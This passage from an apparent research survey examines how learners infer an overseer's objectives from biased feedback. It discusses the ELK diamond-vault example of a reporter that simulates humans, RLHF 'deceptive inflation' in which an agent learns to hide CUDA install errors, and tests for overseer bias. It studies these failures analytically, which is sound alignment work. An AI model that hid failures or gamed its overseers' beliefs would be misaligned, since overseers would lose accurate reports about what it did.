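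Even if the developer has settled on accuracy as the aim, the feedback also fits the objective of saying whatever the overseer would approve. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. But some sequences would tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there. To predict the misleading video, the AI must in some sense represent the tampering. The developer therefore trains another part of the AI, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

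The developer can train the reporter only on cases where people are confident of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do well on those cases. A direct translator puts the AI's conclusions about the vault into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. The two give the same answers as long as people can tell what happened. If the AI steals the diamond in a way no person could detect, the translator reports the theft, but the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

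If the people labelling the training data ever make a mistake, the simulator fits the data better because it reproduces the mistake. In the running example, leaving out the 20 contested kinds of question would only make the reporters fit the data equally well, and Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which one training would then find.

The simulator fits the feedback better than the intended objective does whenever the overseer makes systematic errors, however rare they are. For an ordinary rival to fit as well as the intended objective, an adversary has to corrupt half of the judgments on which the two disagree. But the simulator disagrees with the intended objective exactly where the overseer makes systematic errors, so the disagreement share h always equals the corrupted fraction η. Reducing the overseer's systematic error rate from 20% to 1% only cuts the simulator's lead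 from 20 judgments per 100 to 1. Random errors don't add to this lead because the simulator cannot predict them.

Favouring simpler reporters is no more reliable. The translator could be more complex than the simulator, even though modelling everything about how people reason sounds more complicated than translating a few concepts. A person's model of the world has a fixed size, while the AI's can keep growing. If the AI represents the vault in terms of atoms or fields, translating this into "the diamond is in the room" could take a longer program than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is not particularly realistic, but they want a method that works even in the worst case. They are more hopeful about penalising reporters for the computing time they use, since a translator can reuse conclusions that the AI has already reached. They could not rule out that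 this penalty would work with cleverly chosen training data.

The diamond is either in the room or not, so it is clear what counts as a mistake, and Christiano and colleagues consider only questions of this kind. Their difficulty is getting the learner to adopt an objective the developer has already chosen, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's learner has to find out what the objective is.

### How people read one another's values

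People constantly judge what others want and when others have made a mistake, and their judgments often agree. This seems to contradict the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. These "normative assumptions" concern which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. For example, assuming that overseers get what they want more often than not rules out the anti-rational and reversed explanations of the confident overseer, but it is not enough to choose between accuracy and confidence.

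Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show how naturally we make such assumptions. Alice has strong cards, but Bob is betting very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants to win money and judges from the cards that Bob's hand is probably worse. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and judges from his manner that his hand is better. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain the call. We could learn more by watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but only if we assume that she wants the same thing in both situations.

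Looking inside Alice's brain might also help. If we found that she estimated her chances of winning from the cards and called because her chances were good, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know which signals in her brain represent the cards, Bob's behaviour and winning.

It is unclear how many normative assumptions a learner would need. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples of bias are almost enough. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that an AI that understood human concepts might only need to be told to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. It would then inherit people's blind spots along with their insights. People's agreement on an assumption doesn't prove it correct, since they may share a bias.

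### Values as the result of reflection

There may be no fixed values behind a person's behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences do not capture the full meaning of human values, and that using a utility function leaves out the possibility that some values are not comparable. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who treat departures from rational choice as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences behind them. Christiano thinks that progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question was not well defined than to answer it. If the overseer has no reward function, there is no correct way to split its feedback into values and errors.

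We could instead define people's values as whatever they would conclude after enough reflection. Christiano and colleagues sketch one such definition. You judge only what happens to you over the next 24 hours, and use that judgment to choose whom to trust with the next one, normally a slightly later version of yourself. That person does the same, and so on for many steps. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like best. This definition doesn't require dividing anyone's behaviour into a planner and a reward. An overseer's judgment would be a mistake if the last person in the chain would reject it.

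But this definition still needs a way to tell growth from damage. Suppose a brilliant marketer picks a ten-second advertisement for you, and five years later you decide to devote your life to making paperclips. Christiano and colleagues would detect the manipulation by looking at the many other ways your life could have gone, since you would value paperclips in hardly any of them. They point out that this test could fail if people need a particular kind of air to think clearly and most other atmospheres would slowly drive them mad, because sanity would then look like the anomaly. To get both cases right, someone has to decide which influences on a person's judgment count as errors.

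Small errors at each step could also add up. Christiano and colleagues consider this risk reasonable and essentially inevitable, because people's everyday choices already shape who they become.

### The same problem in welfare economics

Economists have traditionally inferred what is good for people from what they choose, assuming that people choose rationally. Behavioural economists study how people depart from rationality, so they need another way to judge welfare. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, argue that choices alone would not reveal well-being even if everyone were perfectly rational. Someone who always shares money may enjoy sharing, or may do it only to avoid guilt, in which case they would be happier without the option to share. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, adds that letting people choose whether to have that option doesn't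 settle this, because they might feel just as guilty about avoiding it.

Bernheim also describes the reverse explanation, in which "masochistic" people choose what is worst for them. If economists allow for such people, they can reverse any theory. He accepts that this is contrived, but asks on what grounds economists should rule it out, since people's choices cannot rule it out.

His example of impatience is more ordinary. Suppose that a person making a choice gives a benefit that day a weight of 1 and the same benefit on any later day a weight of 0.7. The table gives two of several explanations for this pattern.

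| | Today | Tomorrow | The day after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the person's choices | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| True weights if the present attracts them irrationally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| True weights if they worry irrationally about the distant future | 1 | 0.7 | 0.49 |

The two explanations predict the same choices but differ on which ones are mistakes. If this person could give up 10 units of benefit today to get 12 the day after tomorrow, they would refuse, because they treat the later 12 units as worth only 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 today. Refusing is a mistake if they are irrationally drawn to the present, since 12 is more than 10. It is the right choice if they worry too much about the future, since the 12 units are then worth only 5.9. They would accept if they could get 16 units, which they treat as worth 0.7 × 16 = 11.2. Accepting is right if they are irrationally drawn to the present, but a mistake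 if they worry too much about the future, since the 16 units are then worth only 7.8. Observing more choices cannot show which explanation is correct, because both predict the same choices.

Kőszegi and Rabin are more optimistic, and show how a plausible assumption can let economists infer preferences and mistakes together. In their example, a coin has just landed heads three times. Someone chooses a bet that pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails over one that pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails. With a fair coin, the chosen bet is worth $102.50 on average and the rejected one $105. After three tails, the person makes the same choice with heads and tails swapped, and with no previous flips they choose the bets with the higher average payoff. If we assume that money is worth the same to them whichever way the coin lands, they must believe that tails is more likely after a run of heads, which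 is the gambler's fallacy.

Knowing about the mistake helps reveal a preference. Suppose that after three heads, the same person chooses between two bets. The first pays four apples for heads and four oranges for tails, and the second pays five oranges for heads and five apples for tails. They prefer the first. Because they expect tails, they are choosing four oranges over five apples, so they must like oranges more.

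The assumption about money is essential, because a perfectly rational person who enjoyed betting on tails after a run of heads would make the same choices. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that such a rational explanation always exists. They prefer the gambler's fallacy because it is psychologically realistic and predicts what people will do in other situations. A developer would have to defend a model of an overseer's errors on similar grounds.

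Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, compare options using a person's choices rather than hidden preferences. Roughly, they count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. If the choices conflict, they leave the question open. By this standard, an overseer that always picks the confident answer makes no errors. If it sometimes picked the hesitant answer, for instance when it had more time, the contested questions would be undecided unless there were grounds to disregard some of its choices. Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to disregard choices, but say the pattern of choices cannot determine which ones.

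They also have to separate the options from the conditions under which someone chooses, because conditions can affect the choice without affecting how good the options are. Confident phrasing is hard to classify. Bernheim and Rangel give how information is presented as a typical condition, which would make the overseer's attraction to confidence irrelevant. But they also suggest that a feature belongs to the option if it stays the same when someone else chooses, as a car's colour does. Users read the same confident phrasing whoever picked the answer, so by this test it is part of the answer, and the overseer may simply like it.

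## What can be recovered by assuming a model of the overseer

If an overseer can err in any way, its feedback is consistent with every objective. To learn about the objective from feedback, a developer must therefore assume a model of the overseer, a rule for how its objective and beliefs produce its feedback. Stronger assumptions let a learner infer more from the same data, but if one of them is false, the learner can become confident in the wrong objective.

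### Comparisons that follow the model exactly

The standard model makes the strongest assumptions, namely that the overseer sees everything that happens and that its choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Under these assumptions, unlimited comparisons reveal the difference in total reward between any two courses of behaviour. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that these differences are enough to determine the best policy.

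The model can recover this much because it assumes the overseer makes no systematic errors. If an overseer picks a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one in 60% of its judgments, the formula gives the wrong answer a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The standard error of that estimate is about 0.06 after 1,000 judgments and 0.006 after 100,000. If the overseer wants accuracy, the lead should be negative, so more data makes the learner more certain of a wrong estimate.

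### Rewards that behaviour leaves open

Assuming other models of the overseer narrows the objective to a set of candidates rather than a single one, which theorists call partial identifiability. The remaining ambiguity can be harmless if the same policy is optimal for every candidate, however many there are, but it can be dangerous with as few as two candidates if their optimal policies differ.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out this set for the three most common models of how rewards produce behaviour. The first assumes that people choose optimally, the second that they value some randomness in their choices as well as reward, and the third that they are Boltzmann-rational. A Boltzmann-rational person in situation s takes action a with probability proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the best discounted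 total reward they can expect after that action and β is how consistently they choose.

These choices reveal only differences in Q between actions in the same situation, so they cannot reveal two kinds of change to the reward. The first adds a bonus for entering a situation and subtracts it on leaving, with the amounts set to cancel after discounting. This shifts the value of every plan from a given starting point equally, so the same plan stays best. The second moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. For example, an action with two equally likely outcomes is worth 5 whether their rewards are 10 and 0 or 0 and 10. But if the first outcome becomes 90% likely in a new environment, the action is worth 9 under one reward and 1 under the other. Candidate rewards that agree in the environment where the developer observed the person can therefore disagree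 in a new one.

Perfectly optimal choices leave even more open, because they show which action is best but not by how much.

### When the model is slightly wrong

No realistic model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so Skalse and Abate also derive the precise conditions under which inference still works when people depart from each standard model. Some departures are harmless. For example, if a person chooses twice as consistently as the learner assumes, the learner infers rewards twice as large as the true ones, but the same policy is still best.

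A wrong discount factor can do more damage. Suppose a person chooses between 10 points now and a prize worth 12 points one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the prize is worth 10.8 now. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.5 can explain the same choices perfectly, but only by valuing the prize at 21.6. If it later chooses between that prize and one worth 15, both available at the same time, it will wrongly pick the prize worth 12.

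A model can also predict behaviour almost perfectly and still imply the wrong reward. If an overseer picks the better of two answers 99.9% of the time, the implied lead of the better answer is 6.9 points. If the overseer picks it 99.99% of the time, the implied lead is 9.2 points. The choices in these two cases differ about once in 1,100 comparisons. But a policy that gains 1 point and carries a 12% risk of giving the worse answer is worthwhile at the first lead and not at the second. In experiments by Chan and colleagues, which Skalse and Abate cite, wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced them.

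### Preferences that change with time

Even a correct model of the overseer may not be enough to recover the objective. Most work on inferring rewards assumes exponential discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight γ^t. People seem to be closer to hyperbolic discounting, with weight 1/(1 + kt), which can make them change their minds as time passes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits that follow have a reward of 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home, worth 0. After the person buys the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

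Skalse and Abate prove that, for any form of non-exponential discounting, a person's observed behaviour does not generally identify the correct optimal policy. A second set of rewards for the gym shows how this can happen. Suppose the person judges each action by the best plan that follows it, without foreseeing a change of mind.

| | Buying | Exercising | Benefits | Value of buying at the start | Value of exercising after buying | Best plan at the start |
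|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the benefits | −1 | −16 | 30 | 1 | −1 | Buy and exercise |
| Likes owning a membership | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Buy and go home |

A Boltzmann-rational person would make each choice with the same probability in both rows. A learner given the discounting rule still can't determine whether to help this person exercise.

### An overseer who sees only part of what happened

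Lang and colleagues relax a different assumption, that the overseer sees everything. Their overseer sees only some of what the agent did, forms a belief about the rest, and compares the returns (total rewards) it expects given that belief. Standard RLHF treats these comparisons as judgments of what really happened, so it trains the policy that looks best to the overseer.

In the main example, an agent that has installed a graphics driver can stop there, install CUDA (a package for running calculations on Nvidia chips) with normal logging, or install it with a command that hides error messages. The overseer reads only the log. Stopping gives a return of 1, a successful installation 11, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −5. If the agent stops, or hides a failed installation, the log contains nothing about CUDA. An overseer who thinks these two explanations equally likely values such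 a log at (1 − 5)/2 = −2. One who is 90% sure of a hidden failure values it at −4.4.

The table gives average returns when the installation has a 50% chance of success.

| Policy after installing the driver | True return | Apparent return at 50% suspicion | Apparent return at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Install with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

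At 50% suspicion, RLHF trains the agent to hide its failures. The agent switches to honest logging at a suspicion of 5/6 (83%), and simulations matched this prediction.

Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. A policy shows it, relative to a reference policy, if the overseer overestimates its returns by more on average and also rates it higher. They contrast it with overjustification, in which the overseer underestimates the policy's returns by less on average, but its true return is lower. For example, suppose the installation has only a 10% chance of success and the overseer is 90% suspicious. Stopping is best, with a true return of 1, but the overseer estimates its return as −4.4. Attempting the installation with normal logging has a true return of −2.5, which the overseer estimates correctly. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably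 fail, because doing so shows the overseer that it isn't hiding anything.

They also prove that, if what happens fully determines what the overseer sees, at least one of the two failures must occur whenever RLHF prefers a worse policy to the best one. A policy's apparent return equals its true return plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so a policy that looks better than the best one but is actually worse must have a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate, or both. Both can occur with the confident overseer. If it wants accuracy and believes that confident answers are always right and hesitant ones always wrong, a learner that always answers confidently gains 20 points of overestimate per 100 questions and avoids 20 points of underestimate.

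### What knowing the overseer's beliefs adds

Lang and colleagues prove that if the learner knows exactly what the overseer believes after every observation, unlimited comparisons determine returns up to a constant and an "ambiguity". The ambiguity consists of every change to the rewards that alters some returns but leaves the overseer's expected return unchanged for every observation.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent chose to hide errors. If the overseer thinks both cases are equally likely, the learner can infer only their average return from the feedback. The learner could add 100 to the return for success with hidden errors, subtract 100 from the return for success with normal logging, and still fit every comparison. It would then value hiding errors at 53 and normal logging at −46.5, so it could learn to hide errors even with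 a perfect model of the overseer's beliefs.

In a second example, knowing the overseer's beliefs is enough. The agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a Python package. Installing NumPy leaves a log entry only if it fails, so the overseer can't tell a silent success from no attempt. But it can see failures both with and without Python installed, and it can see when the agent does nothing. Feedback on these cases determines the penalty for a failure, and from that the value of stopping after Python. The value of a silent success can then be worked out from the feedback on the ambiguous log.

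In four small simulated tests where standard RLHF chose the wrong policy, a learner that knew the overseer's beliefs chose the right one three times. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback was not enough to determine the objective.

People don't form beliefs about every detail of what an AI system did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead assume that an overseer thinks in terms of features, such as accuracy and confidence, and adds up how much it values each. The method requires knowing which features an answer has and which ones the overseer believes it has. The feedback then determines the objective if we can write the real features of every possible answer as a weighted sum of the believed features of answers the overseer has judged.

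The confident overseer fails this test. Suppose an answer's features are (accuracy, confidence), and the overseer believes confident answers are (1, 1) and hesitant ones are (0, 0). Its feedback reveals only the sum of the values it places on accuracy and confidence. But a confident wrong answer is (0, 1), which is not a weighted sum of (1, 1) and (0, 0). Adding one confident answer that the overseer can see is wrong would make it possible to recover the two values separately, even if the overseer still misjudged the others. Lang and Forré give the example of a reviewer who missed the only security vulnerability in the code under review. The reviewer's feedback is compatible with an objective that rewards vulnerabilities until someone adds code in which the reviewer notices one.

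The learner's model of the overseer's beliefs will contain errors. Lang and colleagues prove that when no ambiguity remains, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. The size of the errors in the returns depends on how clearly the overseer's beliefs separate the features. Suppose an overseer who values only accuracy gives 1 point to a confident answer it is sure is right. The overseer then scores a second confident answer, and the learner's estimate of the overseer's belief about that answer is off by 15 percentage points.

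| Overseer's belief that the second answer is right | Its score | Belief the learner assumes | Inferred value of accuracy | Inferred value of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 15% | 1.18 | −0.18 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 75% | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The first learner still gives accurate answers, but the second would choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one.

### Beliefs about what happens next

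An overseer who judges a short clip of an agent's behaviour may also be judging what they expect to happen next. In an example from *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024), a robot must reach a treasure on a grid. The overseer wrongly believes that a robot that leaves the grid on the left will reappear on the right, so they prefer a clip in which the robot moves to the left edge. A learner that assumes the overseer's beliefs are correct would infer that the left edge is itself rewarding.

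Marklund and Van Roy score each clip by the rewards within it plus an estimate of the future value of its last position, and fit both to the overseer's choices. The estimate can be wrong without distorting the rewards, because two clips that end in the same position have the same expected future, and a choice between them depends only on the rewards within the clips. Marklund and Van Roy prove that any rewards that fit all the choices this way also rank complete futures as the overseer would. The result requires the overseer to imagine every clip continuing by the same rules and to expect the clip's effects to fade eventually. The method separates values from false beliefs about the future, but it doesn't help with the confident overseer, whose false beliefs are about the answer it is reading.

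Overseers can also be wrong about the agent's abilities. Someone who wants a car to arrive quickly might prefer a short road along a cliff if they expect good driving, and a longer road if they don't. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, bound the cost of such a mistake. If the labeller misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained policy loses at most

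δ / (1 − γ).

With δ = 0.5, this comes to 5 points for a discount factor γ of 0.9 and 50 points for 0.99. The labeller prefers the wrong action only if it is worse by δ or less, but the policy can repeat the mistake at every step. The proof assumes noise-free preferences and a policy that obeys all of them without generalising from one situation to another.

Dandekar and colleagues define δ in a way that can make their formula understate the loss. They measure it from an "ideal" belief, meaning one that leads to the best policy the labels could produce. Suppose a risky action gains 1 point if the agent plays well afterwards and loses 1 if it plays badly, while a safe action gains nothing. The trained agent would always play well. A labeller who expects good play 51% of the time prefers the risky action, so this belief counts as ideal. At 49% the labeller prefers the safe action, and the agent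 gets about a point less. The two beliefs differ by only 0.04 in value, so with γ = 0.9 the formula would allow a loss of only about 0.4. The proof works if the ideal belief is also accurate, which is how the paper describes it elsewhere. The paper also applies the formula to several mistakes at once, using the largest δ. The argument supports only a limit twice as high, because the errors from undervaluing the best action and overvaluing a worse one add up.

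In a simulated grid with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the labeller thought it did. Results were best when the labeller's belief was correct at three of the four levels of randomness. They also showed people videos of a simulated car driving well or crashing, then asked them to compare other clips. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more often. The difference between the two groups was small but statistically significant, although neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. A learner that ignored people's beliefs about how well the car drives would have inferred different objectives from the two groups.

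### Inferring preferences and beliefs together

Economists have long used dynamic discrete choice models to infer people's preferences and beliefs from sequences of choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that these models and a leading approach in machine learning use the same formula for choice probabilities but interpret it differently. In the economic version, people always choose what is best for them, and their choices look random only because the observer can't see all their reasons. In the machine-learning version, the randomness is part of the objective. If an overseer picks the hesitant answer in 20% of its judgments, we can't tell from the formula alone whether those were slips or choices made for unrecorded reasons.

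Rawat and Rust's equations show how little behaviour reveals about rewards when beliefs are also unknown. Let π(a|s) be the observed probability of action a in situation s. Choose any discount factor γ, any beliefs p(s′|s, a) about what follows each action, and any value V(s) for each situation. Then the reward

r(s, a) = V(s) + ln π(a|s) − γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′)

reproduces the observed choices exactly. The last term cancels whatever the person expects to happen next, so the total value of an action is V(s) + ln π(a|s), and the choice formula turns this back into π(a|s).

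The same trade-off appears in a single comparison. Suppose an overseer picks the confident answer 80% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 1.39. If it thinks that answer is 40 percentage points more likely to be accurate and values nothing else, it values accuracy at 1.39/0.4, or about 3.5. If it thinks both answers are equally likely to be accurate, it must value something else about the confident answer, such as its confidence.

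Economists often also assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match how the world works. They can then estimate those beliefs from records of what followed each action. For the confident overseer, this would mean assuming that it knows how often confident answers are right, which is what the developer doubts.

Some applications don't need to separate preferences from beliefs. For example, a system that recommends the kinds of routes people choose can succeed without knowing why they choose them. Rawat and Rust describe one that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

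### Narrow and broad models

A developer can choose how much error the model of the overseer allows. For the overseer who picks the confident wrong answer 60% of the time, suppose confident phrasing can mistakenly raise an answer's score by at most b. The observed lead of 0.41 is then the true lead plus whatever the phrasing added.

| Assumed effect of confident phrasing | True lead of the confident answer | Answer the learner should give |
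|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | Confident |
| Between 0 and 0.3 | 0.11 to 0.41 | Confident |
| Between 0 and 1 | −0.59 to 0.41 | Undecided |
| Any amount | Any number | Undecided |

The first row is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives a precise answer but is wrong if the overseer wants accuracy. The last row can't be wrong about the size of the bias, but the learner can't learn anything about the objective from it. The middle rows are useful only if the developer can justify the limit on b, for example by measuring the bias on tasks with known answers.

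Lang and Forré prove a general version of this trade-off. They say a broader model covers the true one if it can reproduce every combination of objective and feedback that the true model allows. The broader model's ambiguity is then at least as large as the true model's. But if the broader model has no ambiguity, the learner recovers the right objective without knowing the true model. They suggest building covering models from the internal representations of large AI models, but the proposal is preliminary and they report no experiments.

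Broadening the model of the overseer doesn't always add ambiguity. Marklund and Van Roy's model includes overseers who ignore the future, since their estimates of future value are zero, and it still recovers the right rewards for them. This works because an overseer's beliefs affect a clip's score only through the clip's last position, so they cancel out when comparing clips with the same ending.

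### Which modelling errors the data can expose

Feedback can show that a model of the overseer is wrong only if no objective the model allows would produce that feedback. The Bradley-Terry model makes some testable predictions. If the overseer prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model implies that A's reward is 1 higher than B's and B's is 1 higher than C's. A's reward is then 2 higher than C's, so the overseer must prefer A to C 88% of the time. A measured rate of 60% would refute the model, given enough judgments. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but nine differences in reward determine all 45 probabilities, which leaves 36 independent checks.

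Other errors show up only if the developer also restricts the objective. The learner with the wrong discount factor valued the delayed prize at 21.6 instead of 12. If the prize came after two steps, the person would value it at 9.7 now, but the learner would predict 5.4. Choices at both delays would therefore expose the mistake, provided the prize is worth the same whenever it arrives. If the learner can assign the prize a different value at each delay, it can fit both sets of choices with the wrong discount factor. Similarly, a learner that wrongly assumes exponential discounting can explain the unused gym membership by assuming the person enjoys buying it. A developer who knows that buying it is purely a cost can rule out that explanation.

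A bias towards confident phrasing can pass all of these checks. If it adds the same amount to the score of every confident answer, the leads still add up correctly in all 45 comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model then fits perfectly, and the learner treats the bias as part of the objective.

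## Changing what the overseer sees to tell bias from preference

An overseer that is misled by confident phrasing and one that likes it can give the same feedback, however long a learner watches. A developer may be able to tell them apart by changing what the overseer sees. On 80 of the 100 kinds of question in the running example, the accurate answer is also the confident one. Suppose the developer rewrites those pairs so that the accurate answer sounds hesitant and the wrong one confident. An overseer that values confidence now picks the wrong answer on all 80. One that values accuracy still picks the accurate answer on the kinds it can check, say 50, and is misled by the phrasing on the other 30. If the overseer that values accuracy can't check any of the 80, the two still give the same feedback.

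Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used a swap of this kind with 369 people in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They gave the same persuasive style to either the correct or the incorrect side of a debate, and found that the style moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it.

### What an experimenter can add

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) compares observing an agent in one fixed environment with observing it in environments the experimenter chooses. One environment leaves many rewards possible, but if the experimenter can freely choose where each action leads, a small number of experiments recovers the reward, apart from its scale and a constant added to every state. The experimenter doesn't always need this much control. According to *Identifiability and generalizability from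 multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), observing at least two experts with the same reward in sufficiently different environments can be enough.

Both results apply to agents that pursue their rewards without systematic error. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also covers experiments on people who do err systematically. An experiment can distinguish only between explanations that predict different reactions, so someone has to specify beforehand which kinds of error are possible.

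### A user who misperceives outcomes

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, change what the overseer sees to distinguish two kinds of bias from preference. In their model, a user (the overseer) repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail at fixed but unknown rates. The user may misperceive each outcome, but correctly updates their beliefs based on what they think they saw. An observer (the learner) sees only the choices.

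The user chooses by Thompson sampling. In each round they draw one plausible success rate for every option from their current beliefs and pick the option with the highest draw. They therefore still occasionally try options they are unsure about.

The first bias is a fixed misperception. The user sees a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. An option with true success rate μ then appears to succeed at the rate

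uμ + v(1 − μ).

With u = 0.9 and v = 0.3, true rates of 0.5 and 0.8 look like 0.60 and 0.78 to the user. Biechy and colleagues prove that this user makes each choice with the same probability as an unbiased user whose true rates are 0.60 and 0.78.

The proof goes round by round. Both users start with the same beliefs, so they are equally likely to pick the first option. If they pick it, each records a success with probability 0.60, one because of how the option performs and the other because of how that user perceives it. Users with the same record have the same beliefs, so their next choices have the same probabilities. The two users' choices therefore have the same distribution over any number of rounds. In the two-world method's terms, the total variation distance is zero, and the observer can do no better than chance.

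How much this matters depends on u and v. Here the bias shrinks the gap between the options from 0.30 to 0.18 but leaves the better one ahead, so an observer who only wants to recommend the better option can ignore the bias. When u is smaller than v, the ranking reverses. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.9, the same true rates look like 0.60 and 0.42, and the user settles on the worse option. Recommending the user's favourite then loses 0.30 per choice if the user is biased, and recommending the other option loses 0.18 if the user is not. The best hedge is to recommend the favourite 37.5% of the time, which loses about 0.11 per choice in either case.

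The proof also works if the misperception differs between options, a case outside Biechy and colleagues' definition. It therefore doesn't require a user who mistakes most successes for failures, which may seem far-fetched. Suppose a user chooses between a confident assistant that is right 50% of the time and a hesitant one that is right 80% of the time. If the user judges the hesitant assistant correctly but takes 80% of the confident one's wrong answers for right ones, the confident assistant seems to be right 90% of the time, and the user prefers it, as anyone would if that figure were true.

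The result holds only if the observer does not know how well the options perform. An observer who knew the real rates were 0.5 and 0.8 would suspect bias in a user who settled on the 0.5 option. In simulations, an observer who could see the outcomes learned which users were biased, but observers who saw only choices did not. After 500 rounds, a trained classifier given only the choices was right between 49.5% and 50.3% of the time across six sets of parameters, with 20,000 simulated users each.

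### What watching a learner does reveal

Choices still carry information about beliefs. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, show how to infer the differences someone perceives between options from their choice probabilities, for a family of methods similar to Thompson sampling. For the first user above, such an approach could at best recover the perceived gap of 0.18. The estimates also become unstable once the person settles on one option, because many beliefs then lead to nearly the same behaviour.

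*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that the person's average regret falls to zero over time. An observer can then do almost as well as the person by predicting that the person's latest choice is the best one. But the paper proves that no method can always recover how much better that choice is than the alternatives. If the person's bias is permanent, the assumption fails, and copying their latest choice repeats their mistake.

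### Confirmation bias as an error model

Biechy and colleagues' second bias depends on what the user already believes. The user registers every success. When an option fails, the chance that the user registers the failure is at most

C(1 − b)^p,

where b is the success rate the user expects from that option, C is a positive constant and p is greater than 1. With C = 1 and p = 2, a user who expects an option to succeed half the time registers at most a quarter of its failures. A user who expects 90% registers at most one in a hundred.

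This can trap the user, because each failure they mistake for a success raises their confidence and makes them less likely to notice the next failure. Biechy and colleagues prove that, if users do not start out too hopeful about the alternatives, they have a positive probability of staying with a worse option forever. In one simulation, the options succeeded 50%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time, and users began by favouring the first. After 1,000 rounds, biased users had about 17 times the regret of unbiased ones.

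Nobody has shown that observation alone can't detect this second bias, confirmation bias. The impossibility proof covers only fixed misperceptions, whose effect is the same in every round and so can be mistaken for a property of the option. The results below on forced failures cover only confirmation bias. Biechy and colleagues therefore haven't identified any one bias that intervention can detect and observation provably cannot, and they list the passive case for confirmation bias as open. Still, a user who never leaves an option reveals little, since an unbiased user whose option always succeeded would behave the same way.

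### A run of forced failures

The active test makes an option the user likes fail several times in a row. An unbiased user loses faith in the option, but a user with strong confirmation bias sees the failures as successes and becomes more attached to it.

In the main simulation, the user's initial belief about the tested option's success rate is Beta(5, 1), which has an average of 5/6, or 83%. The averages for the two alternatives are 33% and 37.5%. Each outcome the user sees as a success adds 1 to the first Beta parameter, and each one they see as a failure adds 1 to the second. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user expects the tested option to succeed 5/22 of the time, or 23%. A biased user who took every failure for a success expects 21/22, or 95%. The observer concludes that the user is biased if they pick the option again on the next choice.

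Biechy and colleagues prove that this rule has an error rate of at most δ under two conditions. The first is that the biased user probably misses every forced failure. If beliefs about the option start at Beta(A, B), adding up the chances of noticing each one gives the requirement

C × B^p × Σ 1/(A + B + k)^p ≤ δ/6, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, and so on.

With p = 2 and the beliefs above, the sum is about 0.181, so C can be at most 0.092 for an error rate of 10%. The bias at this limit is severe, since the user initially notices about one failure in 390.

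The second condition is that the run is long enough. The proof lists five ways in which the next choice could mislead the observer and holds the chance of each to δ/6. The slowest to become unlikely is that the unbiased user still draws a high success rate for the failing option. One of the alternatives almost never gets a draw below 8.5%, so the proof waits until the failing option almost never gets one above it. For a run of n failures, this means

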